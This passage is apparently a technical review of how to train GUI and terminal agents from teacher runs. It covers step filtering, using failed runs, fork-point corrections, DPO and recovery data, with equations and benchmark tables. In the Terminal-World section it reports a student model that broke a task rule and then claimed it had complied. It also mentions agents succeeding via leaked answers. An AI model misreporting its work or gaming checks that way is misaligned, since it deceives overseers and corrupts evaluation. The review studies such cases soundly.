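On phones, a slow page may cause an agent to repeat a tap. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, describes software that searches all the runs for repeated actions and removes them from the training targets but keeps them in the history. The step that ends the stall, such as pressing Back, remains a target. The student model gets the failed taps as context but is trained only on the change of approach that follows them.

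### Replications

The closest replication on desktop software found a much smaller effect. In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from runs that people had checked, created new tasks that branched off from promising screens, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 carry out those tasks. Their step filter compares the screens before and after each action and drops the step if the action doesn't fit the task or the visible change. They trained three small models with and without the filter. On OSWorld, filtering raised the models' scores from 19.15% to 20.56%, from 7.01% to 7.94%, and from 6.54% to 7.01%.

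Those percentages imply a test of 214 tasks, so the gains are three tasks, two tasks and one. All three results are improvements, but they could easily be due to chance. Wei and colleagues also had less to remove, because their starting runs had no obvious detours and their teacher was newer than WebSTAR's.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) provides further evidence from agents that analyse satellite images by calling software tools instead of using a screen. One set of students learned from error-free expert runs, another from runs with unmasked errors, and a third from runs with masked errors. The masked runs worked best for both sizes of student. If that holds for computer use, developers should not aim for spotless recordings, because a mistake in the history is useful as long as the student isn't trained to copy it.

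*ClawTrack* (2026), which also uses tool-using agents, tests a simpler alternative that scores how well the agent worked throughout each run, then keeps or discards the whole run. At three model sizes, students trained on the 5,000 runs with the highest process scores beat students trained on 5,000 random successful runs. This method needs no mask, but it loses the good steps in the discarded runs.

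### What the student learns from the grader

WebSTAR's filtered student had help that the unfiltered one lacked, because a second strong model chose its lessons. Let $x$ stand for the task, history and screen together, $\mu(a\mid x)$ for the teacher's probability of choosing action $a$, and $g(x,a)$ for the probability that the grader passes it. With unlimited data, a student that minimises the masked loss ends up choosing actions with probability

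$$p^*(a\mid x) = \frac{\mu(a\mid x)\,g(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid x)\,g(x,a')}.$$

Suppose that on some page the teacher scrolls 60% of the time and uses the search box 40% of the time. If the grader passes 30% of the scrolls and 90% of the searches, a student trained on the steps that pass will search 67% of the time. Filtering can therefore change which action is most common, though it can't introduce an action that the teacher never takes.

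WebSTAR's comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of removing noise from the benefit of adding o4-mini's judgement. The thoughts o4-mini writes don't explain the gain. A student trained on good steps without them solved 44.8% of the WebVoyager tasks in a single attempt, slightly more than the 43.3% with them, although the thoughts did increase the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts.

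*SWE-Lego* (2026) comes closer to a clean test, with coding agents. It finds command-line error messages with a simple text search, not a second model, and masks the actions that caused them. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 40.2% to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter one from 50.4% to 52.6%, or about ten more problems out of 500 each time. Masking plain errors therefore helps even without an expert grader, but the gain is much smaller than WebSTAR's ten points. Some of that difference must come from the kind of task, since a misclick on a website rarely produces an error message.

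The source of the gain hardly matters to a developer who has a cheap, capable grader. It matters more when the teacher is already the strongest model available and there is no better judge.

### Judging an action without trying the alternatives

The grader compares actions that nobody has carried out. *CUARewardBench* (Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) defines a step as correct if it raises the probability that the run will succeed. If $V_t$ is that probability before step $t$, a correct step has $V_{t+1} > V_t$, and a redundant one leaves it unchanged. Developers could in principle estimate both values by restoring the software to each state and letting the agent finish the task many times.

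Measuring a single step's effect on $V$ would take an enormous amount of computation. In a successful run, $V$ rises from the agent's initial success rate to 1. WebSTAR's teacher succeeded in 63% of its attempts, so on a typical task the total rise is 0.37, or an average of less than 0.02 per step over 20 steps. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of attempts for each step. A step's effect also depends on which model finishes the run. A shortcut that raises a strong teacher's chance of success may be useless to a small student that can't carry out the steps that follow it.

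So developers rely on a model's predictions, which are far from exact. He et al. checked 100 of o4-mini's scores by hand and agreed with 73. They would have rejected 11 of the 47 steps it passed and kept 16 of the 53 it failed.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests automatic judges on runs chosen to be hard to judge. People labeled every step in runs from 278 tasks, and about 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps were errors. The best automatic judge found 43% of the errors, and just under half of the steps it flagged were errors. Using it to filter those runs would remove about 215 bad steps and 225 good ones, lowering the share of errors from 10% to about 6%. The same judge would probably do better on ordinary runs.

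Their error rate of one step in ten is also far below WebSTAR's "more than half". The standards differ, because o4-mini marks down inferior steps as well as wrong ones. But He and colleagues also rated 48 of their 100 sampled steps as poor, so strict grading can't fully explain the difference. WebSTAR's teacher was a model from early 2025, and a step filter has less to remove when the teacher is better.

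Simple agreement figures are also misleading when few steps are wrong. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two judges to pick correct steps from both successful and failed runs, and reports that the judges agree with people 88.7% and 90.6% of the time. On Wan and colleagues' data, a judge that passed every step would reach about 90% agreement.

### Exploration that looks like waste

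He and colleagues disagreed with o4-mini's grades mainly because it had penalised exploratory steps that weren't wrong. An agent may need to open a menu to find out whether it contains the right setting. The step looks wasted afterwards if the setting isn't there, and a strict grader may reject it even before the result is known if another action seems more direct. He and colleagues kept the grader strict because that produced the best-performing student models.

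A coding agent that tries to reproduce a bug is supposed to cause an error, so SWE-Lego doesn't mask errors that come from reproducing bugs or running tests. The purpose of a step on a website is rarely as clear.

There is no direct evidence that WebSTAR's students explore too little. On Hugging Face's website, where tasks often require searching technical documentation, the smaller student used up its 100 steps on 65% of the tasks, compared with 28% for the teacher. The student may have learned to take direct steps but not to explore efficiently. The filter is unlikely to be the cause, because the student trained on all the steps solved even fewer of those tasks.

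Newer systems aim to judge exploration more fairly by its results. *StainFlow* (2026) scores each step only after the run has ended, because a step's usefulness may not be clear until later. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scores actions both individually and in groups, so a click that opens a menu can share the credit for the choice the agent makes there. Both produce rewards for reinforcement learning, and no one has yet tested whether this use of hindsight would also improve step filtering for supervised fine-tuning.

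## The case for keeping failed runs in the training set

Suppose the agent in the tent shop sorts the list by price, skips the groundsheet, opens the right tent and clicks "Add to basket". The page responds slowly, so the agent clicks again and ends the run with two tents in the basket. Because of that extra click, an outcome filter discards the whole run, including the correct steps before it.

Some developers argue for keeping failed runs because they contain many correct steps, come from hard tasks that successful runs barely cover, and show an agent diagnosing problems and trying to repair them. In the simplest version of this approach, the student model learns to imitate every run, failed or successful, with the same loss.

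### What an outcome filter discards

In the no-recovery model described earlier, a teacher with a 2% error rate completes 36% of its fifty-step runs. With $\epsilon$ as the error rate and $T$ as the number of steps, the average number of steps per run before anything goes wrong, and the part of that number that comes from successful runs, are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\epsilon)^t \approx 31.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T(1-\epsilon)^T \approx 18.2.$$

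The difference of 13 steps per run is in the failed runs, so an outcome filter discards about 42% of the steps the teacher took before its first mistake.

Under the same model, however, a failed run contains on average about 20 good steps followed by 30 bad ones, and a student that imitates the whole run learns both. Failed runs are better training material when the mistake comes late or affects only a detail, and worse when the agent goes wrong early and continues to the step limit.

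If the agent attempts each task only once, discarding a failed run also removes that task from the training set, so strict filtering relies on repeated attempts.

Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the argument about diagnosis in *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents. Filtering for success can remove failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs, which show how an agent responds to trouble. They also warn that the labels on failed runs are noisy and that a student model may learn to get stuck in cycles of repair.

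This argument applies to fewer runs than it seems to. An outcome filter keeps every run in which the agent made a mistake, fixed it and finished the task. The only repairs it discards are those in failed runs, and many of those presumably didn't work.

### The Terminal-World experiment

The most direct evidence for keeping failures comes from command-line agents. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 5,723 tasks, each with a sandbox and automatic tests, and collected one run per task from the model DeepSeek-V3.2. About 60% of the runs failed their tests. They kept all the runs, then compared this choice with several alternatives on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the score after one attempt at each task, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

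| Training data | Runs | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5,700 | 15.7% (14) | 21.3% (19) |
| Reduced set | 2,300 | 12.4% (11) | 18.0% (16) |
| Successful runs only | 2,300 | 10.1% (9) | 15.7% (14) |
| All runs, with failures penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% (8) | 14.6% (13) |

Each student completed five fewer tasks when trained without the failed runs, but removing those runs also cut the data by 60%. The reduced set controls for this because it has 2,300 runs, as many as the success-only set. If it has the same share of failures as the full collection, about 1,400 of its runs are failures, yet both students did better with it than with the success-only set.

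Even this comparison doesn't isolate the value of failures. The reduced set probably includes more of the hard tasks, and its runs may be longer, which would give the student more steps to learn from. With several attempts per task, an outcome filter could have kept some successful runs on those hard tasks.

Each student's lead at equal size is also only two tasks. If the two 8B scores were independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be nearly five points, twice the difference. Using the same 89 tasks for both students reduces that error somewhat. When Cheng and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the lead was three tasks for the smaller student and two for the larger one.

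The loss from dropping all the failed runs is better supported, at eight and six tasks on the three-attempt measure. In the single-attempt scores, both students lose the same number of tasks in every row, a closer match than one would expect from such a small test.

### Many of the failures may have been successes

Cheng and colleagues also used four language models to judge whether the agent had completed the task in 300 of the failed runs. The majority vote was yes for 67.7% of them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most steps in these runs are correct and that the tests often rejected a run over a small detail.

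If the vote is right, about 2,300 of the roughly 3,400 runs that failed their tests were sound, and only about a fifth of the full collection were real failures. Filtering for success would then have removed about two good runs for every bad one, and the success-only set's low score would be more evidence against using a faulty filter than for imitating failures.

The vote may be too generous, since the models read the records of the runs and didn't inspect the results. For example, Cheng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student model whose task was to remove layout warnings from a document by replacing words with synonyms from a given list. It used words that weren't on the list, saw that the warnings were gone, and reported that it had followed the rule. A judge that trusted this report would pass the run.

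### Training the student away from failures

In the last row of the table, the student imitates the successful runs and receives a penalty for making the failed ones more likely. With $D^+$ for the successful runs, $D^-$ for the failed ones and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, a loss of this kind is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau\in D^+}\log p_\theta(\tau) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\tau\in D^-}\log p_\theta(\tau).$$

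Cheng and colleagues attribute its poor result to the correct steps in failed runs. Suppose that 40 successful and 60 failed runs all begin by listing the files in a folder. If $p$ is the student's probability for that step and $\lambda=1$, the step contributes $-40\log p + 60\log p = 20\log p$ to the loss. Training lowers the loss by reducing $p$, so the student learns to avoid a good first step. This happens to any step that is equally common in both kinds of run whenever failures outnumber successes, as they did three to two in Terminal-World.

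The experiment gives good reason to prefer keeping the failures to penalising them. It can't show that penalising them is worse than dropping them, because the penalised students solved only one task fewer than those trained on successes alone.

In 2024, researchers working on text-based agents tried a milder way of marking failures as negative examples. They added a note to the training prompt labeling each run as a good or bad example, then asked only for good runs when they used the model. The student could then learn from failed runs without learning to imitate them.

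### The Terminal-Universe experiment

In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit from failed runs. They rebuilt software projects from the records of old agent runs, generated new tasks in them, and had Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max attempt them. An agent wrote the tests for each task. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter student model on either all the runs or only those that passed, and averaged each version's scores over six rounds of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the same benchmark.

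On tasks within a single project, the student scored 56.0% when trained on all 35,100 runs and 56.4% when trained on the 25,400 that passed. On harder tasks, which required the agent to study one project and add a similar feature to another, it scored 53.2% with all 7,100 runs and 55.4% with the 3,500 that passed.

Nearly 10,000 failed runs therefore didn't improve the student's results on the easier set, and on the harder set the student did better with half the data. Wu and colleagues didn't include an unfiltered set of equal size, but the filtered sets matched or beat the full set despite being smaller.

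The gain on the harder set is also uncertain. Individual rounds varied by two to three points, so the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, not counting variation from retraining the student. The failed runs also did limited damage, since the student scored 46.2% before training and improved considerably in all four cases.

Wu and colleagues keep failures that the agent later repairs. In some of their sessions, a simulated user makes a series of requests and complains when something doesn't work. They remove any failed rounds at the end of a session but keep earlier ones, and about 70% of the 3,079 sessions contain a failure followed by a repair. Adding these sessions to the single-project runs raised the student's score on EvoCode-Bench, a test with long series of requests, from 18.4% to 21.0%. The score was only 18.8% when the added sessions were generated without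 test results to guide the complaints. This supports the claim that students can learn from repairs, though the repairs in these sessions were all successful.

Older evidence also favours filtering. In *AgentTuning* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter student model scored 1.96 on familiar kinds of task when trained on filtered runs and 1.34 when trained on unfiltered ones. On unfamiliar kinds, the scores were 0.65 with filtering and 0.47 without. The Dockerless experiment on coding agents also supported filtering.

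### What could reconcile the two results

The table compares the two experiments. The teacher's and student's own scores come from the version of Terminal-Bench that each group used.

| | Terminal-World, 8B student | Terminal-Universe, one project | Terminal-Universe, two projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed their tests | 60% | 28% | 51% |
| Teacher's score | 38.2% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Student's score before training | 2.2% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
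| Change from dropping failures | −5.6 points | +0.4 points | +2.2 points |

The share of failed runs alone can't explain the disagreement. It was 60% in Terminal-World and 51% on Terminal-Universe's harder tasks, yet dropping the failures had opposite effects.

The difference in the students' starting levels is a more plausible explanation. Terminal-World's smaller student could solve only two of the 89 tasks before training, so even a failed run could teach it how to inspect files, run a program and read an error message. The student in Terminal-Universe could already do most of this, so it had less to gain from the good steps in a failed run and could still learn the bad ones.

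Another comparison by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they trained the same student on 35,800 of the original public runs, its average score across two agent programs fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. Training it instead on an equal number of new runs by Qwen3.7-Max on the recovered tasks, without filtering by outcome, raised the average to 52.1%. Unfiltered data can therefore help or harm the same student, depending on its source.

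A stronger teacher doesn't always produce better students. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared five teachers for command-line and coding agents. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on the tests, but its students did worst, scoring 3.75% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 against 8.61% for students of GLM 4.7. A weaker model may work in a way that is easier for a small student to copy.

The kind of failure could also matter. Terminal-World's teacher followed a step-by-step guide based on instructions people wrote for similar work, so even its failed runs may show a sensible procedure. In a test on 500 tasks, the guide raised the teacher's success rate from 27.6% to 39.6%. The developers removed the guide before training.

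Verifier errors offer a simpler explanation. They would account for both results if most of Terminal-World's "failures" were sound runs and most of Terminal-Universe's were real failures. No experiment has yet varied the student, the teacher and the accuracy of the tests separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Choosing runs by how the agent worked

Some developers now judge a run by the agent's working habits and ignore the outcome. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can succeed by finding a leaked answer, while a failed run may still show careful diagnosis. They use a language model to review the whole run without seeing the test result. It rejects runs that break the rules, keep ignoring feedback or repeat useless actions, but allows mistakes that the agent notices and corrects.

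The reviewer kept 2,852 of about 3,070 runs. The teacher had passed half the tasks in a sample of 100, so if that rate held across all the runs, at least 46% of the kept runs were failures. Training on the kept runs raised a 27-billion-parameter student from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Wu and colleagues' best student, built on the same base model, reached 52.8% with more than ten times as many runs.

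A training set that is nearly half failures can therefore produce a strong student, but we can't conclude that the failures helped. The two projects also used different teachers and tasks, and Zou and colleagues' runs were unusually long, averaging 53 turns. Zou and colleagues don't appear to have trained a student on their successful runs alone.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering runs by behaviour with filtering them by outcome, using agents that train other language models. Students trained on runs selected only for good behaviour scored 30.66 overall, compared with 26.13 for students trained on runs selected only by outcome. The outcome filter improved results in eight of the twelve settings and the behaviour filter in seven, but in two settings the outcome-filtered student never completed a training run. Selecting for behaviour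 seems to have made the student more reliable, though not better in every setting.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a collection of about 22,300 command-line runs from two teachers, of which some 6,600 failed. The failed runs are labeled as failures, so a developer can train on all the runs or only the successful ones.

### Screenshot-based agents

No published experiment appears to have compared training on whole failed runs with training on an equal number of successful ones for a student model that works from screenshots. The command-line results may not carry over to this setting. A failed command usually prints an error message, so the next step shows a response to a known problem. A misclick often produces an ordinary page with no sign of the error. Failed screen-based runs also tend to be longer, so their bad steps weigh more in training.

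Nvidia's ProCUA-SFT is the largest example of screen-based data released without an outcome filter. Jung and colleagues mention discarding only examples with missing screenshots and leave any other filtering to later users. Those users have only the agent's own verdict on each run, which can't identify runs the agent wrongly marked as successful. Student models trained on this data improved, but without a comparison model trained only on successful runs, nobody can tell whether the failed runs contributed.

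Xue and colleagues, who developed EvoCUA, agree that failed runs are valuable but reject imitating them directly. They describe failures as "high-noise but high-information" and use them in preference training, where the student learns to favour a better action over a worse one. They also warn that the model stops too early if the data has too many examples of declaring success, and doesn't know when to stop if it has too few. An outcome filter could worsen early stopping, but failed runs that hit the step limit would make it harder for the model to learn when to stop.

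The closest test on screen-based agents supports keeping parts of failed runs. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that selects good steps from successful and failed runs. When the agent pauses to reconsider or explore, the model keeps only the first such step, so the student learns to question its approach without copying a long detour. Students trained on these steps did at least as well as students trained on complete runs that had passed a checking program.

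## The case for turning failures into corrections and comparisons

Discarding failed runs keeps a model from learning to imitate their mistakes, but it also means the model learns nothing about those mistakes. Some developers therefore look for the step where a run went wrong, work out a better action, and train the model on the correction.

Some methods for learning from failed runs train the student model to prefer the right action to the wrong one. Others train it to copy the right action in the failed run's context. Others record an agent recovering from the mistake and train the student on the recovery.

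### Finding the fork point

EvoCUA's developers place each failed run beside a successful run on the same task or an equivalent one. They look for the *fork point*, the first step at which both runs have reached functionally equivalent states but the actions differ. Here is an invented pair of runs from the tent shop:

| Step | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort the list by price | Sort the list by price |
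| 2 | Click the tent | Click slightly too low, on the repair kit |
| 3 | Click "Add to basket" | Click "Add to basket" |
| 4 | Report the tent and its price | Report the tent and its price |

The fork point is step 2. Both runs contain the same click at step 3, but on different pages, so comparing those two clicks teaches the student little. For this reason, Xue and colleagues consider comparisons between whole runs unsuitable for long tasks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the earlier UI-TARS models did learn from pairs of successful and failed runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends instead pairing single steps from two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged.

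Mistakes like the one at step 2 are common. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns web agents' runs by the states they share and finds that most agents tend to leave the successful path by opening the wrong item's page. In other failures, the agent answers before it has gathered enough evidence, or keeps acting after a successful run would have finished.

### Two preference pairs from one mistake

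Xue and colleagues build two *preference pairs* from each fork point. Each pair contains a better and a worse response to the same situation, and each response consists of a thought and an action.

The first pair covers the fork point. The worse response is the failed run's misclick and the thought before it. To get the better response, a vision-language model searches the successful run for a matching step and carries over that step's thought and action. If no step matches, a general model writes a new response based on the screen.

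The second pair covers the next screen, which in the example is the repair kit's page. The worse response is to carry on and click "Add to basket". The better response is to notice that the page shows the wrong product and plan a way back. This pair trains the student on a screen reached by mistake. However, a model writes the plan, and Xue and colleagues don't describe carrying it out to check that it works.

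### Direct preference optimisation

The student then trains on both kinds of pair with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Let $x$ be the task, history and screen, $y_w$ the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. As before, $p_\theta$ is the student's probability for a response, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The loss is

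$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the student has to move from the frozen copy to make the loss small.

Suppose the student starts with a 30% probability of clicking the tent and a 40% probability of the misclick. Both ratios are 1, so the term in brackets is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Training then raises the probability of clicking the tent to 60% and lowers that of the misclick to 10%. The ratios become 2 and 1/4, and the difference between their logarithms is $\log 8 = 2.08$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.595.

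The comparison loss can't drop below zero, and it changes the student model less as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. A direct penalty on failed runs has no such limit, and it can also suppress the good steps a failed run took before it diverged from the successful one.

But a falling loss doesn't guarantee a better agent, because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. It would also be 0.595 if the tent click fell from 30% to 15% and the misclick from 40% to 2.5%, since the ratios 1/2 and 1/16 also differ by a factor of 8. The student would then be less likely to click the tent than before training, and most of its probability would go to actions that aren't in the pair.

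### What the preference stage added

Xue and colleagues report how much each stage of training added to the score on OSWorld-Verified, measured from the end of the previous stage:

| Stage | EvoCUA-32B | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | +3.13 points | +3.69 points |
| Preference pairs | +3.21 points | +3.02 points |
| Second cycle of both stages | +1.90 points | +1.82 points |

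A three-point gain is about 11 of the 369 tasks. The preference stage added roughly that much on two different base models, so the gain is unlikely to be chance.

It is less clear that the failures were needed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the initial training, one round of training on successes and one round on preference pairs together added 8.85 points. Three rounds on successes alone had added 8.12 points to an early version of the same model. Training on additional successful runs might therefore have produced the same gain as the pairs. Xue and colleagues don't compare the preference stage with an equal amount of extra training on successes, and they don't report separate scores for the two kinds of pair.

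The method also fits poorly with the paper's own insistence on strictly on-policy data, meaning runs produced by the current version of the model being trained. The paper suggests that other data may undo earlier progress, yet the better response in a pair can be text that a different model wrote.

### UI-Voyager's corrections from sibling runs

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Voyager*, use fork points without preference pairs. Their student, a 4-billion-parameter model from Tencent, operates phone apps. It attempts each task several times, and the shortest successful attempt serves as the teacher for the failed ones. Software then compares the runs:

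1. It crops the status bar from each screenshot, shrinks the image, converts it to grey and measures how similar it is to the screenshots in the other run.
2. If two screens match and the screens after them match too, the actions had the same effect and the software moves on.
3. If two screens match but the next ones differ, it marks a fork point. Later steps of the failed run can match only the same step of the successful run or later ones, which keeps the two runs in order.
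4. It builds a training example from the failed run's history and the successful run's thought and action.

The student trains on these examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In one task, the agent has to move an X through a maze. A failed run and a successful run reach the same screen at step 12, where the agent presses "Right" into a wall in the failed run and "Down" in the successful one. The student trains on "Down", with the failed run's history as context. EvoCUA uses only the first step where a failed run diverges from a successful one, but this method can find several. If the agent presses "Right" three times, all three steps can become corrections.

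Three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning first raised the student's score on AndroidWorld from 37% to 73.2%. Fork-point training then raised it to 81.0%, averaged over 64 runs of the test. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, started from the same 73.2% and levelled off at about 76%. Lin and colleagues also found that fork-point training had the highest success rate on each of the ten tasks where the starting model did worst, while GRPO and PPO made little progress on them.

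The student learns from its own successes at this stage, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's judgement, as it might in WebSTAR. But it's still unclear how much the failed runs' histories contributed, because the ablations compare fork-point training with reinforcement learning but not with fine-tuning on the same successful steps in their original context.

The 81.0% also exceeds the reported human score of 80.0%, but the student had practised on the same kinds of task. Lin and colleagues made more than 7,000 training tasks from AndroidWorld's own templates by changing details such as dates, quantities and file names. Comparing the student with GRPO and PPO is more informative than comparing it with people or with other companies' models.

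When software matches screens by appearance, an animation or a blinking cursor can make the same state look different, so the software misses a fork point. A small grey thumbnail can also hide a difference that matters. In the tent shop, the list of results looks almost the same whether the basket is empty or already holds a repair kit. A correction copied from the run with the empty basket would teach the student to add the tent and leave the repair kit in the basket. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing several frames at a time and using the text on the screen.

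### Recording recoveries

A correction at a fork point covers one step, but undoing a mistake may take several. The agent may have to open the basket, remove the repair kit and find the list again. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone agent, makes the same distinction. Developers can write a single correction from a stored run, but they have to run the device again to get a complete recovery.

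Researchers at the company StepFun and three universities collect such recoveries in *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026). They found that failures are concentrated early in a run, so they let the student begin each task and then help it finish:

1. The student attempts each task several times. Gemini 3 Pro reads the attempts and writes a short guide with a plan, the controls that matter, traps to avoid, and signs that the task is complete.
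2. The researchers keep the tasks that the student fails alone but completes with the guide.
3. On each of these, the student works without the guide for between 1 and 20 steps, which can take it into an off-trajectory state.
4. The same model then continues with the guide.
5. If a checking program and a language-model judge both accept the result, the student trains on the steps after the handover. A loss mask covers the earlier steps.

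The guide doesn't appear in the training examples, so the student has to learn to recover without it. The process then repeats with the improved student.

On OSWorld-Verified, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 32.7% to 55.1%, a 10-billion-parameter student's from 24.1% to 53.2%, and a 30-billion-parameter student's from 31.9% to 58.4%. The training data also included successful runs by several more advanced models, so the gain can't be attributed to the recoveries alone.

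A second test measured recovery more directly. The original student took the first few steps of 142 tasks that it had failed, and another model took over without any guide. The completion rate rose from 18.9% before training to 39.2% after it for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 18.8% to 50.3% for the 30-billion-parameter model. The test shows that the trained student recovers more often, but not that the recovery data was the reason, because a model that had improved at every kind of task would also do better here.

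The ablations cover only the first round of training, with the 8-billion-parameter student. The student scored 39.9% without the guides and 45.7% with them. Handovers spread over all 20 steps also worked better than handovers limited to any five-step range, which scored between 41.0% and 43.2%. The wider range may have produced more training runs as well as more varied ones.

Bu and colleagues search for mistakes more deliberately. They organise all attempts at a task into a tree, where runs with the same opening steps share a branch. After four ordinary attempts, the system expands the tree for 32 rounds. In each round, it finds a screen on a successful branch where the agent often proposes a wrong action, and starts a new attempt there to discover new kinds of failure. It also returns to a mistake on a failed branch and tries again with advice drawn from neighbouring runs.

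To test the result, they built GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 cases in which an agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on 100,000 steps from each source:

| Source of the training steps | Success after an error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| With the search for new failures | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| With the recoveries | 18.1% | 19.5% |
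| With both | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training data and compute were about equal, so this is the best controlled evidence that recovery data helps screen-based agents. The recoveries made a large difference after an error, but on their own they added only 1.4 points to the ordinary OSWorld score.

Models recover more easily when they take over early. Bu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student completed 49.7% of the cases at the shallowest setting and 33.2% when it started five steps later. OpenCUA-32B fell from 45.5% to 25.9% over the same range. At the later starting point, the environment has probably moved further from the goal, and the history contains more misleading steps.

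The source of the mistakes matters too. Bu and colleagues trained a student on human recordings without examples of reflection, and it scored 15.3% on OSWorld. Replacing a tenth of the steps with reflections on people's errors raised the score to 16.1%, and using reflections on agents' errors instead raised it to 18.8%. People and agents evidently make different mistakes. But the agents' errors came from three other models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student learns even more from its own.

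Training on too many reflections hurts the student's performance. Performance peaked when reflections made up 10% of the training steps. At 30%, the student scored 14.8%, worse than with no reflections. Bu and colleagues also saw their finished models reconsider unnecessarily and waste steps. A student trained mostly on screens where something is wrong may learn to suspect errors that aren't there.

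### Ranking failures by how far they strayed

*BEYOND SUCCESS AND FAILURE* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes cruder use of fork points, to decide how strongly each failed run should count. Its method, LACL-GUI (length-aware contrastive learning), raises the probability of successful runs and lowers that of failed ones, by amounts that vary from run to run.

The method compares each failed run, screen by screen, with the shortest successful run on the same task. If the screens match for the first $d$ steps and the failed run has $T$ steps in total, its number of erroneous steps is

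$$E = T - d + 1.$$

Let $\bar s$ be the average change in the log-probability of the run's actions since the last update. The weight of the run among the failures is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar s + \epsilon\,(E-\mu)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a weighted average of $E$ over the failed runs. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.03 and $\lambda$ to 1. The adjustments average out to zero, so they mainly move pressure from some failures to others. A similar term favours shorter successful runs.

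Suppose one failed run follows the successful one for 10 steps and then wanders until step 30, so $E = 21$. Another leaves after two steps and ends at step 3, so $E = 2$. With equal $\bar s$, the long run gets $e^{0.03\times 19}\approx 1.8$ times the weight of the short one. Gu and colleagues' claim that the method penalizes failures less when they diverge later is therefore true only of runs of similar length. Here the method penalizes the run that got much further more heavily than the one where the agent declares success after three steps.

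The 8-billion-parameter student scored 50.0% on 222 tasks selected from OSWorld, compared with 47.2% for GRPO and 47.3% for the same method without the length terms, a lead of six tasks. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 44.5%, compared with 42.2% and 43.0%. Gu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 222 tasks and reported the checkpoint with the best test score, so the result is weak evidence of performance on new tasks. They also introduced the terms for successes and failures together, so the ranking of failures may have contributed only part of the gain.

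### Compared with online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning needs no fork points. The student attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training changes the probability of the actions before the student tries again. GRPO, the most common version, samples a group of attempts at the same task. If $R_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, every action in attempt $i$ gets the same score,

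$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each action in those two scores $+1.73$ and each action in the six failures scores $-0.58$. Training makes actions with positive scores more likely and actions with negative scores less likely. An opening step that all eight attempts share gets a total of $2\times 1.73 - 6\times 0.58$, which is zero apart from rounding. The scores for good steps that are equally common in successes and failures therefore roughly cancel out. Within a single failed run, however, a misclick gets the same negative score as the correct steps around it, so the student needs many attempts to tell them apart.

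In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 24,000 tasks with programs to check the results, and selected nearly 3,000 for reinforcement learning. Their sampler favours tasks that the student solves about half the time. A 9-billion-parameter student's score on OSWorld rose from 41.8% to 68.7% with the sampler, and to 63.7% without it.

Three of the projects trained 8-billion-parameter models from the same Qwen3-VL family, which allows a rough comparison:

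| Model | Main use of failed runs | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | Preference pairs at fork points | 46.1% |
| StepFun's 8B student | Guided recoveries | 55.1% |
| SCALECUA-Qwen3-VL-8B | Online reinforcement learning | 67.7% |

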